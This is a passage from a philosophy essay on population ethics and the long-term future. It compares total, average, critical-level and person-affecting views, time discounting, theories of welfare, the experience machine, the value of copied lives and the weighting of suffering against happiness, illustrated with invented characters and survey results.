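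The length of a life raises the same problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future society could contain a few beings with extraordinarily long lives, or could consist mostly of digital beings that are run for one task and then shut down. If extra years add less and less to lifetime welfare, the total view favours more, shorter lives. Ines could count a happy being that exists for an afternoon as a loss, because its lifetime welfare may fall below her critical level. Her verdict on a program that restarts every morning also depends on whether she treats it as one long life or as thousands of short ones.

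### Making people happy and making happy people

Many people think the formulas wrongly ignore whether anyone benefits. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Person-affecting views explain this neutrality by holding that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. If nobody can be better off for having come into existence, creating a happy person isn't an improvement, since nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed.

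Neutrality about creating people fits how people usually think about duty. A couple who could have had a happy child and chose not to haven't wronged anyone. But as the philosopher John Broome has argued, strict neutrality is hard to state consistently. If adding someone with welfare 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person with welfare 10, then the two additions are equally good, even though the person would clearly be better off with 10.

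Another difficulty, which Parfit called the non-identity problem, arises when policies change who is born. Suppose a government uses up resources, and people two centuries later have worse lives as a result, though still good ones. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so none of those people would have existed without it. The policy is therefore not worse for any of them, and on a simple person-affecting view they have no complaint.

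Hardly anyone is neutral about creating a person who will only suffer. The *asymmetry* is the view that adding happy lives is neutral but adding miserable ones is bad. One defense is that existing can be worse for someone than never existing, but can't be better. This looks arbitrary, although the philosopher Jacob Nebel has argued that it is more defensible than it seems. A separate position is that new happiness counts, but suffering counts more.

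Joan accepts the asymmetry. Maria offers her a galaxy with 10²⁰ lives, nearly all happy, in which one life in a million has welfare −10. Joan thinks the happy lives add nothing, so she values the galaxy at −10¹⁵ and would rather leave it empty. If Maria could prevent every miserable life by giving up 1% of the happy ones, Joan would no longer object. Someone who is neutral about adding miserable lives as well as happy ones would not object to the original galaxy. Some philosophers have concluded that the asymmetry favours human extinction, because future generations will inevitably include some miserable people. Others, including Nebel, dispute the inference.

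### Lives outside anyone's control

Victor's plan for a single person assumes that nobody else ever lives. But many people and animals have already lived, and others may live too far away for us to affect. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove that if this background population is large enough, average views imply nearly the same choices as critical-level views.

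Suppose *Z* beings exist whatever anyone does, and their average welfare is *b*. Adding *N* people with average welfare *A* changes the overall average by

*N* × (*A* − *b*) ÷ (*Z* + *N*).

If *Z* is far larger than *N*, the bottom of the fraction hardly changes when *N* does. The gain is then almost proportional to *N* × (*A* − *b*), which is the critical-level formula with *b* as the critical level. Victor will divide his million units as Maria does if the background population has average welfare 0, and as Ines does if its average is 3. His disagreement with both women would then depend partly on facts about the background population.

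Tarsney and Thomas contrast the total and average views with an example of ten billion people who have welfare 1. One option raises all of them to 2, and another creates *n* new people with welfare 1.5. The total view favours the second option once *n* passes about 6.7 billion, because 1.5*n* then exceeds the 10 billion gained from the first. The average view favours the first option however large *n* is. But if we add a vast background population with average welfare 0, the average view also favours the second option once *n* passes about 6.7 billion.

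The background population is already large. By a deliberately low estimate, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived in the last 500 million years. Even if mammals are weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, those mammals are equivalent to about 10¹³ people, a thousand times the present population.

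These numbers affect how much the average view implies people should sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe such as extinction. Tarsney and Thomas consider ten billion people today with welfare 1, a possible future population of 10¹⁷ with welfare 2, and a 50% risk of losing that future. They set the background population's average welfare at 0. Their results imply that cutting the risk by one in a billion would be worth these sacrifices:

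| Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% |

The total view also gives about 2%, whatever the background population.

But past animals alone wouldn't make Victor agree with Maria about how to use many galaxies. Suppose he has 10⁵² units, and the only other beings are 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates with average welfare 0. In the ln(*r*) model, his best plan is to create about 3 × 10²² people with welfare 68, just enough to outweigh the animals in the average. Maria would create about 4 × 10⁵¹ people with welfare 1, so his plan would be almost worthless to her. They would agree only if there were far more beings out of reach, which probably means other civilisations. Nobody knows whether any others exist, but if civilisations like ours are common, more than 99% of them are out of reach, because the universe is at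 least 154 times larger than the part we can reach.

Victor could reply that only those who live from now on should count. Tarsney and Thomas answer that two people who both accept this rule can defeat their own aims. Suppose Ann first creates either someone with welfare 0, who will die before Bob acts, or someone with welfare −1, who will live afterwards. Bob then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If Ann creates the person with welfare 0, Bob will ignore that life and create the single person. Ann counts both lives, so for her the average is 3. If she creates the person with welfare −1, Bob will create the three, because that gives an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. Ann therefore creates the person with welfare −1, even though creating the person with welfare 0 and then the three would have been better by both their standards.

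Several egalitarian views, which penalise inequality, similarly come to resemble prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to helping the badly off. The average view also loses some of its appeal. If the background population has an average welfare of 0, the view implies that adding a huge number of lives barely worth living can be better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones. If the background average is positive, it implies that adding enough mildly good lives can be worse than adding tormented ones. The average view can have either problem, whereas a view that adds up separate lives with a fixed critical level has only one of them.

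### People who are unsure

Someone who finds the average view most plausible may still give the total view some chance of being right. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord considered a person who multiplies the value of each option on each view by their confidence in that view, then chooses the option with the highest sum. When populations are large enough, this person follows the total view or a critical-level view, even with little confidence in either, because the stakes on those views grow in proportion to the population while the stakes on the average view don't.

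We can apply this to the choice between raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and creating *n* people with welfare 1.5. Suppose Victor is 99% confident in the average view and 1% confident in the total view, and there is no background population. We choose units so that raising the present generation's welfare has the same value on both views. His 1% confidence in the total view is then enough to make creating the new people the better option once *n* exceeds roughly 350 billion, which is far fewer people than a galaxy could support.

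Greaves and Ord's result suggests that people who are unsure which view is right could agree on filling galaxies and still disagree about how good each life should be. In the same units, someone with 1% confidence in the total view and 2% in a critical level of 3 would act as if the critical level were 2, while someone with those confidences reversed would act as if it were 1. They would disagree only because of views that neither finds likely, but the gap is large enough that one would see the other's plan as worthless.

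The argument depends on the choice of units, and a different choice could give the average view more influence. Many people also object to basing their decisions on a theory they consider 99% likely to be false. They could instead follow the view they find most likely, or cap the influence of any one view, and then population size would not settle the matter.

### Welfare in the distant future

A person can also give welfare less weight the later it occurs. Economists call the rate at which this weight falls the *pure rate of time preference*. At 1% a year, a life ten years from now counts for about 9% less than the same life today, but the reduction compounds over long periods. The table shows how many lives at a later date would count as much as one today.

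| Annual rate | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 147 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1% | 2.7 | 21,000 | 2 × 10⁴³ |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, even the 10⁵⁸ digital lives in Bostrom's estimate would together count for less than one present life if they all began 14,000 years from now.

Discounting future welfare is different from discounting money. An extra pound will probably do less good for richer descendants, and some future benefits may never arrive because people may die out first. Someone can accept both reasons for discounting and still give future welfare full weight.

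For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists who had published on discounting. The median recommendation for the overall discount rate was 2%, and over three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Their answers varied more on pure time preference, the rate at which welfare is discounted only because it comes later. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the average was 1.1%. Two economists can therefore recommend the same overall rate for a flood barrier, one because future people will be richer and the other because future people's welfare counts for less. They would disagree far more about the value of happy minds a thousand years from now.

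The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928, since pain doesn't seem to hurt less because it happens later. The usual defence of discounting is that without it, each generation would have to make enormous sacrifices for the many that follow. That may justify special concern for people alive now, but it doesn't obviously justify discounting at a steady annual rate. Someone could give all future people half the weight of present ones and still care equally about people in the years 3000 and 13,000.

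Moorhouse and MacAskill include the wrong discount rate among the ways a rich civilisation could lose most of its potential, because people might use up resources quickly instead of slowly and efficiently. Suppose waiting 1,000 years would allow a star to support 100 times as many happy lives. For someone who doesn't discount, using the star now achieves only 1% of the best possible value. For someone who discounts at 1% a year, the later lives are worth only about 0.5% as much as the immediate ones. Each would therefore lose at least 99% of the possible value, by their own standards, if the other decided when to use the star. Someone who discounts at 0.1% a year would choose to wait.

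### How people answer these questions

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants to find out what non-philosophers think. They recruited participants through the online platforms Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and those in the studies described below were from the United States.

In three experiments, participants judged what percentage of people in a world must be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. In the first, 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 people in which some constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, they answered that 76% had to be happy. When everyone experienced both states, participants said people had to be happy 75% of the time.

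Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the next experiment, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with mild states at −1 and +1.

| | Mild suffering | Extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Mild happiness | 65% | 82% |
| Extreme happiness | 62% | 72% |

Another 278 participants read that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and equally intense, and that an hour of each would leave a person exactly neutral overall. On average, they still wanted 62% of the people to be happy, or each person to be happy 60% of the time. But the most common answer was 51%, and the 37% of participants who answered 50% or 51% weighed happiness and unhappiness equally.

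In the experiments on creating people, by contrast, participants judged adding a happy person to be about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 participants to imagine a million people with neutral lives and rate the effect of adding one person, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. Even adding a neutral person scored slightly above the midpoint, at 4.23. Another 369 participants rated the effect of adding one person as larger in an empty world (5.64 for a happy person and 2.38 for an unhappy one) than in a world of ten billion neutral people (4.74 and 3.14), but in each world the two ratings were again about equally far from the midpoint. Fewer than 2% of participants chose the options "the question makes no sense" or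 "I don't know".

These answers don't fit Narveson's neutrality or the asymmetry. An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears (2019) had similar results. Nearly 75% of his respondents thought both a possible child's happiness and its suffering were relevant to a couple's decision to have it, while 15% thought only the suffering was. But someone can believe a happy child would improve the world and still think parents have no duty to create one. Nor do any of these answers show how much people would sacrifice to create anyone.

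To test sensitivity to numbers, Caviola and colleagues asked 789 participants to choose between civilisations that would last millions of years and differ only in size. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger).

| Lives in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
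|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

A strict believer in the average view would have chosen 4 throughout. Participants wanted fewer unhappy people at every size, but their preference for more happy people faded and then reversed as the population grew. The median ideal size for the happy civilisation was 1.5 million, though some participants may still have worried about crowding or assumed that other civilisations existed elsewhere. The median for the unhappy civilisation was 100, which Caviola and colleagues couldn't fully explain, since zero would have avoided all the misery.

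In the remaining experiments, participants cared about both total and average welfare. They even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, an implication that makes the average view hard to accept. When prompted to reflect, they shifted towards preferring the population with the better total.

David Reinstein assessed the study for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. He called the study a strong start but wanted follow-up before anyone drew confident conclusions about people's intuitions. Answers seem to depend on the wording. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, cites another survey in which participants imagined pushing a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, compared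 with three to one when they judged a world of lovers and torture victims without having to create it.

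## What makes a life good: pleasure or many things

Maria, Ines and Victor disagreed about how many people to create, but they all measured a life by its *welfare*, which is how well it goes for the being that lives it. People who agree about numbers can still disagree about what welfare consists of. Most philosophers hold a version of one of these views:

- *Hedonism*: only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go well or badly.
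- *Preference satisfaction*: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if they don't enjoy it.
- *Objective-list views*: things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The list usually includes pleasure.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 53% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory, 19% preference satisfaction and 13% hedonism. Objective list theories are a form of *complex value*, the view that many distinct things are good in themselves.

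Elsa is a hedonist, Priya thinks welfare is getting what you want, and Leon thinks several different things are good in themselves. All three would pay for an old farmer's cataract operation. Elsa would pay because his poor sight makes him miserable, Priya because he wants to see, and Leon because he could read again and recognise his grandchildren. They agree partly because sight is a means to nearly everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the goods people say they want mostly make their experiences better too. But this overlap depends on how human brains work, which is why people both want company and enjoy it. Someone who could design minds from scratch could build one that felt bliss and had no need for friends.

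### What each would do with a planet

Suppose Elsa, Priya and Leon each receive a planet and enough energy to run minds on it. They all accept the total view and agree that software can feel.

Elsa would cover hers in pleasure-producing hedonium, which might look like a warehouse of computers from outside. The minds inside would need no memory, language or company unless these made the bliss stronger or easier to produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such minds "happiness machines". They note that someone who holds an objective list theory could think a future full of them had lost almost everything of value, because the minds have no real autonomy and never grow. Priya would object that the minds have no desires to satisfy.

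Priya's own planet could be even stranger. If every satisfied want counts, the design that needs the fewest resources may be a mind that desperately wants something that is true anyway, such as 7 being a prime number. Parfit raised a similar problem by imagining a drug that gives you an overwhelming desire for another dose every morning. You always have another dose, and it brings you no pleasure. Few people think taking it would improve their lives. Priya could reply that most people want not to be addicts, so the drug frustrates a more important want. That reply doesn't help with a mind she builds from nothing, because it has no earlier wants to frustrate.

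She would also have to decide whether her minds must be conscious, since a program could have goals and achieve them without feeling anything. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* describes a strong intuition that life is never good or bad for a being with no experiences. It considers five explanations of the intuition, and the option of rejecting it, and finds considerable drawbacks in each. If Priya's minds felt nothing, Elsa would consider the planet no better than an empty one.

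Leon would want a society whose members learn things, make friends and attempt projects that might fail. These lives need memory, surroundings and other people, so they probably take more energy than lives of bliss. The table gives invented scores for one mind of each kind.

| | Bliss mind | Easily satisfied mind | Full life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Pleasure | 10 | 0 | 10 |
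| Satisfied wants | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Other goods on Leon's list | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Elsa gets 10 points per unit of energy from bliss minds and 1 from full lives, so Leon's society has a cross-value of 0.1 to her. It also has a cross-value of 0.1 to Priya. Elsa and Priya each place no value on the other's planet.

Leon's score depends on how he combines the goods on his list. If he adds them, a full life is worth 60 points, or 6 per unit of energy, while a bliss mind is worth 10 per unit. He would then fill his planet with bliss minds, even though he thinks the other goods in a full life are worth five times as much as its pleasure. He would choose full lives only if those goods were worth more than nine times as much. If he multiplies pleasure by the other goods, bliss alone is worth nothing, so he would choose full lives. Many people who believe in complex value may therefore have an ideal future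 much like Elsa's, unless they think pleasure is worth little without the other goods.

The size of these losses depends on the energy costs, which nobody knows. If a full life used only 1.1 units of energy, Elsa would get 91% of her best possible score from Leon's society, so their disagreement would matter little.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who introduced it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and revised it in *The Examined Life* (1989). He imagined a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You could feel yourself writing a great poem, or loving someone who loves you back, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In the later version you enter for life and forget that you chose to. Friendly aliens run the machines and anyone can have one, so you needn't stay behind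 to help others. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and the usual argument runs as follows:

1. If only experiences affect welfare, entering the machine would make nearly everyone's life go better.
2. Most people wouldn't enter, even when they consider only what is good for themselves.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. So experiences are not all that matters to welfare.

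*The Experience Machine*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the third step has to be an inference to the best explanation, because the fact that most people value wealth doesn't prove that wealth is good in itself. A hedonist can therefore answer the argument by finding a better explanation for why people refuse the machine.

Preference theorists seem to avoid the problem, since most people want to live in reality and wouldn't get that in the machine. But their view also implies that the minority who want to enter would be better off inside, which many people find just as hard to accept.

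Hedonists have several other explanations for why people refuse. Some people worry that the machine will break, although Nozick stipulates that it won't. Others think of their duties. In Guido Löhr's 2018 study, philosophers said they wouldn't leave a husband and son, and one answer was that a girlfriend "would be sad". The most discussed explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 1994 the legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested testing for it by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in.

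### What people choose

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, ran that test on philosophy students. The students imagined learning from a reliable source that they had spent their lives in an experience machine and could now leave. Each version of the scenario went to 24 students.

| What they learned about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
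| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the 13%, which makes the effect look much larger than it does in the full results in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. The groups were also so small that chance could easily have moved the 54% by twenty percentage points in either direction.

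A deeper problem is that the reversed question doesn't remove status quo bias. Rowland (2017) notes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that it makes the machine the status quo, so the bias now favours staying inside. Even so, about half of those who knew nothing about their real life were willing to give up everyone they had ever met to live it. The results suggest that both familiarity and reality matter to people.

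In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias in stages. His participants were marketing and philosophy students; 79 answered Nozick's original question and 82 answered the final version. The middle two figures below come from the differences he reported between versions.

| Version | Share who chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
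| A clearer scenario with fewer distractions | about 32% |
| The same choice on behalf of a stranger | about 44% |
| A stranger who has already spent half his life in a machine | 55% |

Making both options equally familiar accounts for only the last 12 or so points, although having people choose for a stranger was also meant to weaken their attachment to their own lives. In the final version, the stranger, Boris, has had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Rowland observes that someone could value reality for its own sake and still send Boris back into the machine, because so much pleasure outweighs the value of living in reality.

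Rowland therefore asked 81 people recruited online what Boris should choose if he would be equally happy either way. Of these, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey didn't let people say that the two lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

A hedonist could still choose reality in that case. If the pleasure is equal and you are 99% sure that only pleasure matters, you lose no pleasure by choosing reality, and you are protected if you are wrong. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Rowland's survey shows that people give reality some weight, but not that they would give up much for it.

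In later studies, answers varied with the details of the scenario. In Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven's experiments (2018), 29% of participants accepted the machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone on the pill still sees the world as it is, so refusing it expresses a wish for feelings that fit the facts, not for contact with reality. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), presented at a workshop, reports two further surveys. In one, 140 Americans considered a machine in which they would meet only simulated people, and 42% thought they should accept. In the other, another 101 also read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% thought they should accept.

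Philosophers are less willing to enter the machine. In the PhilPapers survey, about 77% said they wouldn't and 13% said they would. Their training may not make these answers more reliable. Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the question, and just as likely to ignore its rules. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes refusals to psychological biases, and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

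Planning a planet doesn't require anyone to move into a machine and leave friends behind. The planner creates minds that have never lived anywhere else, so neither status quo bias nor duty to family gives a reason against it. A simulation could also contain many real minds who know and love one another. Leon might be satisfied with that, since his list includes friendship and doesn't require physical surroundings. He and Elsa would then disagree about minds that have no friends and learn nothing, which few of these surveys asked about.

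### Bliss, boredom and waste

Elsa can accuse Leon of waste, because in the planet example each of his citizens uses as much energy as ten bliss minds but feels no more pleasure than one. If only experience matters, Leon gives up nine-tenths of the possible good so that people can write novels and have careers. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention that a generally tolerant society might ban its most valuable goods because it considers them unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. If it banned artificial bliss, Elsa would consider that an enormous loss, even though none of the inhabitants would notice it.

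She also argues that her planet sounds bleak because people imagine it from outside, where they see only racks of machinery. A person in love would look dull too, to someone who saw only the brain. Matthew Silverstein, a philosopher who defends hedonism, argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to be for other things. On his account, people came to value friendship for its own sake because friends often made them happy.

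This explanation is less persuasive because it applies to pleasure too. Evolution presumably made pleasure attractive because it guided animals towards food and mates. If the origin of a desire shows that its object has no value of its own, then neither pleasure nor friendship has any. Elsa needs another reason to trust the desire for pleasure. She might say that anyone who feels pleasure can tell directly that it is good, but Leon could say the same about understanding something for the first time.

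Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom that replays one excellent experience forever, which is a version of Elsa's planet. Unlike Yudkowsky, Elsa thinks boredom matters only because it is unpleasant, so she thinks a mind that never feels it has no need for novelty. You can test whether you agree with her by imagining someone who hears the same song a billion times and enjoys it every time as if it were new. If you think something is missing, you value variety as an end.

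Even hedonists disagree about whether repeating a pleasure makes a life better. The philosopher Ben Bramble holds that a pleasure adds nothing to a life if it merely repeats an earlier one. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) challenges this view by applying it to pain. If repeated pains do make a life worse, Bramble is treating pleasure and pain differently without an obvious reason. If they don't, two people who had already felt every kind of pleasure and pain could go on, one to eternal bliss and the other to eternal agony, and their lives would be equally good.

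### Whether a copy adds anything

If some arrangement of matter produces more pleasure than any other, Elsa will want to build it over and over. Leon might object that the billionth copy of a life adds nothing, even though it feels exactly the same to live as the original. Whether copies add value is a separate question from what makes a life good, because people can agree that a life is excellent and still disagree about the value of a second one just like it.

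Part of the question is whether two identical brains have two experiences or share one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that they have two. If they shared one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain and so would be harmless. And in an infinite universe, which he thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state already exists somewhere, so nobody could cause new pain or pleasure. Whether you were conscious would also depend on whether some distant brain had already been in the same state as yours, so you might become conscious at 10:32 tonight and stop at 10:34.

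Zuboff (1990) disagrees. In *One Self*, he imagines surgeons exchanging your body with a duplicate's, one small piece at a time. No single exchange seems to move you to the duplicate's place, yet by the end you seem to be there. He concludes that you were in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whatever we decide about who is where.

A discussion under *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online forum post, separates two reasons for caring less about copies. Two identical copies might share a single experience, or they might have two experiences that aren't worth twice as much as one. The number of experiences is a question of fact, although no measurement could settle it, while their worth is a question of value.

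In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines that the whole history of the cosmos happens again in exactly the same way. The repeat might be worth as much as the original, less but still something, nothing, or it might be bad enough to make the total worse. People often value rare things, and a billion Mona Lisas would presumably be worth little each, but the preference for rarity might only be a habit learned from markets.

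He thinks repeating an experience is worth something. Suppose a goldfish with a thirty-second memory is swimming around a ring-shaped pool. Each lap takes two minutes, so every reed and stone seems new to it. If you stopped the fish and explained that it had done all this before, it would still want to carry on, and stopping it would deprive it of something good.

The goldfish example is a strong argument against ending a happy life just because it is repetitive. It is weaker evidence for creating copies, because the fish already exists and wants to see the next bend, while a copy that was never made has no wishes to frustrate. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people could agree with Schwitzgebel about the fish and still see no reason to create a copy of it.

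### A cosmos of copies

Suppose a civilisation creates 10²⁰ copies of the best possible life, and the first copy has a value of 1. The total value of the copies depends on how quickly the value of each additional copy falls.

| Value of each further copy | Total value of 10²⁰ copies |
|---|---|
| The same as the first | 10²⁰ |
| Less than the first, but never below a tenth of it | at least 10¹⁹ |
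| 1/*n* for the *n*th copy | 47 |
| Half that of the previous copy | 2 |
| Nothing | 1 |

Schwitzgebel concludes that infinite repetition would have infinite value if the value of each repeat doesn't shrink towards zero. Someone who accepts this would get a large part of what they want from Elsa's galaxy, while someone whose values match any of the last three rows would get almost nothing.

Leon would lose far more under Elsa's ideal than she would under his. Suppose that making 10²⁰ lives very different from one another lowers their average value from 1 to 0.5, because most of them can't be the best life. Elsa would score the varied galaxy at half of her ideal. If exact copies add nothing by Leon's standard, he would score the varied galaxy at 0.5 × 10²⁰ and Elsa's at 1, so her ideal would have a cross-value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to him.

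If Leon objected only to exact copies, Elsa could remove most of that loss while using almost none of her resources. She could give each mind a different set of trivial details, such as the order in which it saw certain colours. A set of 193 such details, with two options for each, would give enough combinations to make all of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives different.

But most people who dislike a galaxy of copies want lives that differ in what people love, attempt and believe, not just different colours. Such differences are harder to combine with maximum pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if diversity matters, a future of almost identical lives, each perfected individually, could lose nearly all of its value. Leon would also need to say how different two lives must be. If there are only a million worthwhile kinds of life, then by his own standard a population of more than a million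 must include repeats.

The view that repeated lives add no value faces a further problem if the universe is infinite. Schwitzgebel argues that such a universe would contain endless duplicates of everyone on Earth. Every life Leon could create would then already exist elsewhere, so he would have no reason to create any of them. He could avoid this conclusion by counting only repeats within the civilisation he is planning for, but he would then have to explain why a copy in the next galaxy makes a life less valuable while one beyond our reach does not.

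### Why two hedonists may still disagree

Elsa might disagree even with Magnus, another hedonist who also thinks copies are as good as originals. Like the rival factions Carlsmith describes, they might want different kinds of hedonium.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if value adds up across space and time, there must be some best arrangement of matter to repeat as often as possible. It might be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or it might be a brief, simple bliss on a computer as small as a sugar cube. They suspect that the best arrangement produces far more value from the same resources than nearly any other. As evidence, they cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy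 of love, though Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating. A few human memories are also weak evidence about what other minds could feel. But if the best experiences are so exceptional, choosing the wrong one to repeat could lose most of the value a galaxy could hold.

The hedonist John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind than others, and that the best judges were people who had experienced both kinds. Nobody has experienced both the joy of love and whatever a mind the size of a planet might feel, so nobody meets his standard for comparing them. Elsa and Magnus may also disagree about what pleasure is. If pleasure is a particular feeling, they should look for the process that produces the most of it. If it is any experience that a mind likes for its own sake, they could build a mind that intensely likes something very simple.

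People could know exactly what every mind feels and still disagree about how to count it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether to measure an experience by clock time or by how long it seems to last. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, notes that small animals and digital people might experience time very differently from us. Suppose a slow mind feels one hour of bliss per clock hour, while a fast mind feels a thousand but uses a hundred times as much energy. For the same energy, the fast mind produces ten times as much bliss measured by felt time, but only a hundredth as much measured by clock time.

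| Hours of bliss per unit of energy | Fast mind | Slow mind |
|---|---|---|
| As it seems to the mind | 10 | 1 |
| By the clock | 0.01 | 1 |

If Elsa counts felt time and Magnus counts clock time, she will build fast minds and he will build slow ones. Magnus's planet would give Elsa 10% of what she could have had, and her planet would give Magnus 1% of what he could have had.

They might also disagree about how many minds a machine contains. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program. Someone slices every component in half lengthwise and slips a thin sheet of insulation between the halves. This makes two computers doing the same thing and, on his view, two streams of experience instead of one. If the insulation leaks a little, he thinks the number of experiences can be a fraction between one and two. Elsa could then double the bliss on her planet without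 adding any metal, and might go on slicing until the wires were too thin to work. If Magnus thinks that identical brains share a single experience, he will see no gain from the slicing and will count only one happy mind on her planet of perfect copies.

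## How much suffering weighs against happiness

Elsa and Magnus planned planets that contained nothing but pleasure. A civilisation spread over many galaxies would probably contain some suffering too, and people disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for it. This disagreement changes few choices today. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord argues that suffering doesn't count for more than happiness, but he also thinks that relieving suffering is often the most effective way to do good. He and someone who gave suffering a hundred times as much weight would therefore both pay for painkillers, for example.

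### The exchange rate

Let *k* be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. If a share *f* of all experience is suffering and the rest is happiness, the value of the future is

(1 − *f*) − *kf*.

A future of pure happiness scores 1 and an empty universe scores 0. If *f* is the share of experience that is suffering, and *k* is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, a future's value falls to zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *k*). Elsa thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering, so *k* = 1 and a future is better than an empty universe until half of all experience is suffering. For Vera, *k* = 100, so the limit is 1/101, or just under 1%. For Nils, *k* is infinite, so any suffering makes a future worse than an empty universe.

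| Share of experience that is suffering | Elsa (*k* = 1) | Vera (*k* = 100) | Nils (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.899 | Worse than nothing |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.01 | Worse than nothing |
| 2% | 0.96 | −1.02 | Worse than nothing |

At 2%, Elsa thinks the future is nearly perfect, while Vera thinks it is about as bad as a painless future would be good.

Using a single *k* for all suffering is a simplification. Someone might set *k* at 1 for headaches but hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture. The effective rate also rises as a civilisation grows if the total value of happiness has an upper limit and the total disvalue of suffering does not.

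### Where the suffering would come from

If preventing suffering required no sacrifice, all three would prevent it and the exchange rate would hardly matter. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts the possible sources of vast future suffering into three kinds: side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes. The suffering of neglected digital workers would be a side effect, deliberate harm could include punishment and cruelty in war, and animals on seeded planets would suffer from natural causes. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that decision-makers might let some suffering continue out of respect for people's autonomy.

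Conflict could also lead to torture through blackmail. A reader commenting on Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) pointed out that a threat to create suffering works only against someone powerful who cares about suffering. The futures most likely to contain vast bliss might therefore also be the most likely to contain vast agony. Another comment raised the question of whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats.

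Nobody knows whether minds could function without pain. A designer might try to replace it with "gradients of bliss", so that touching a hot stove felt merely less wonderful than not touching it. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says he remains very confused about why animals need both. Even if minds without pain are possible, he doubts that our robot descendants would build them out of kindness.

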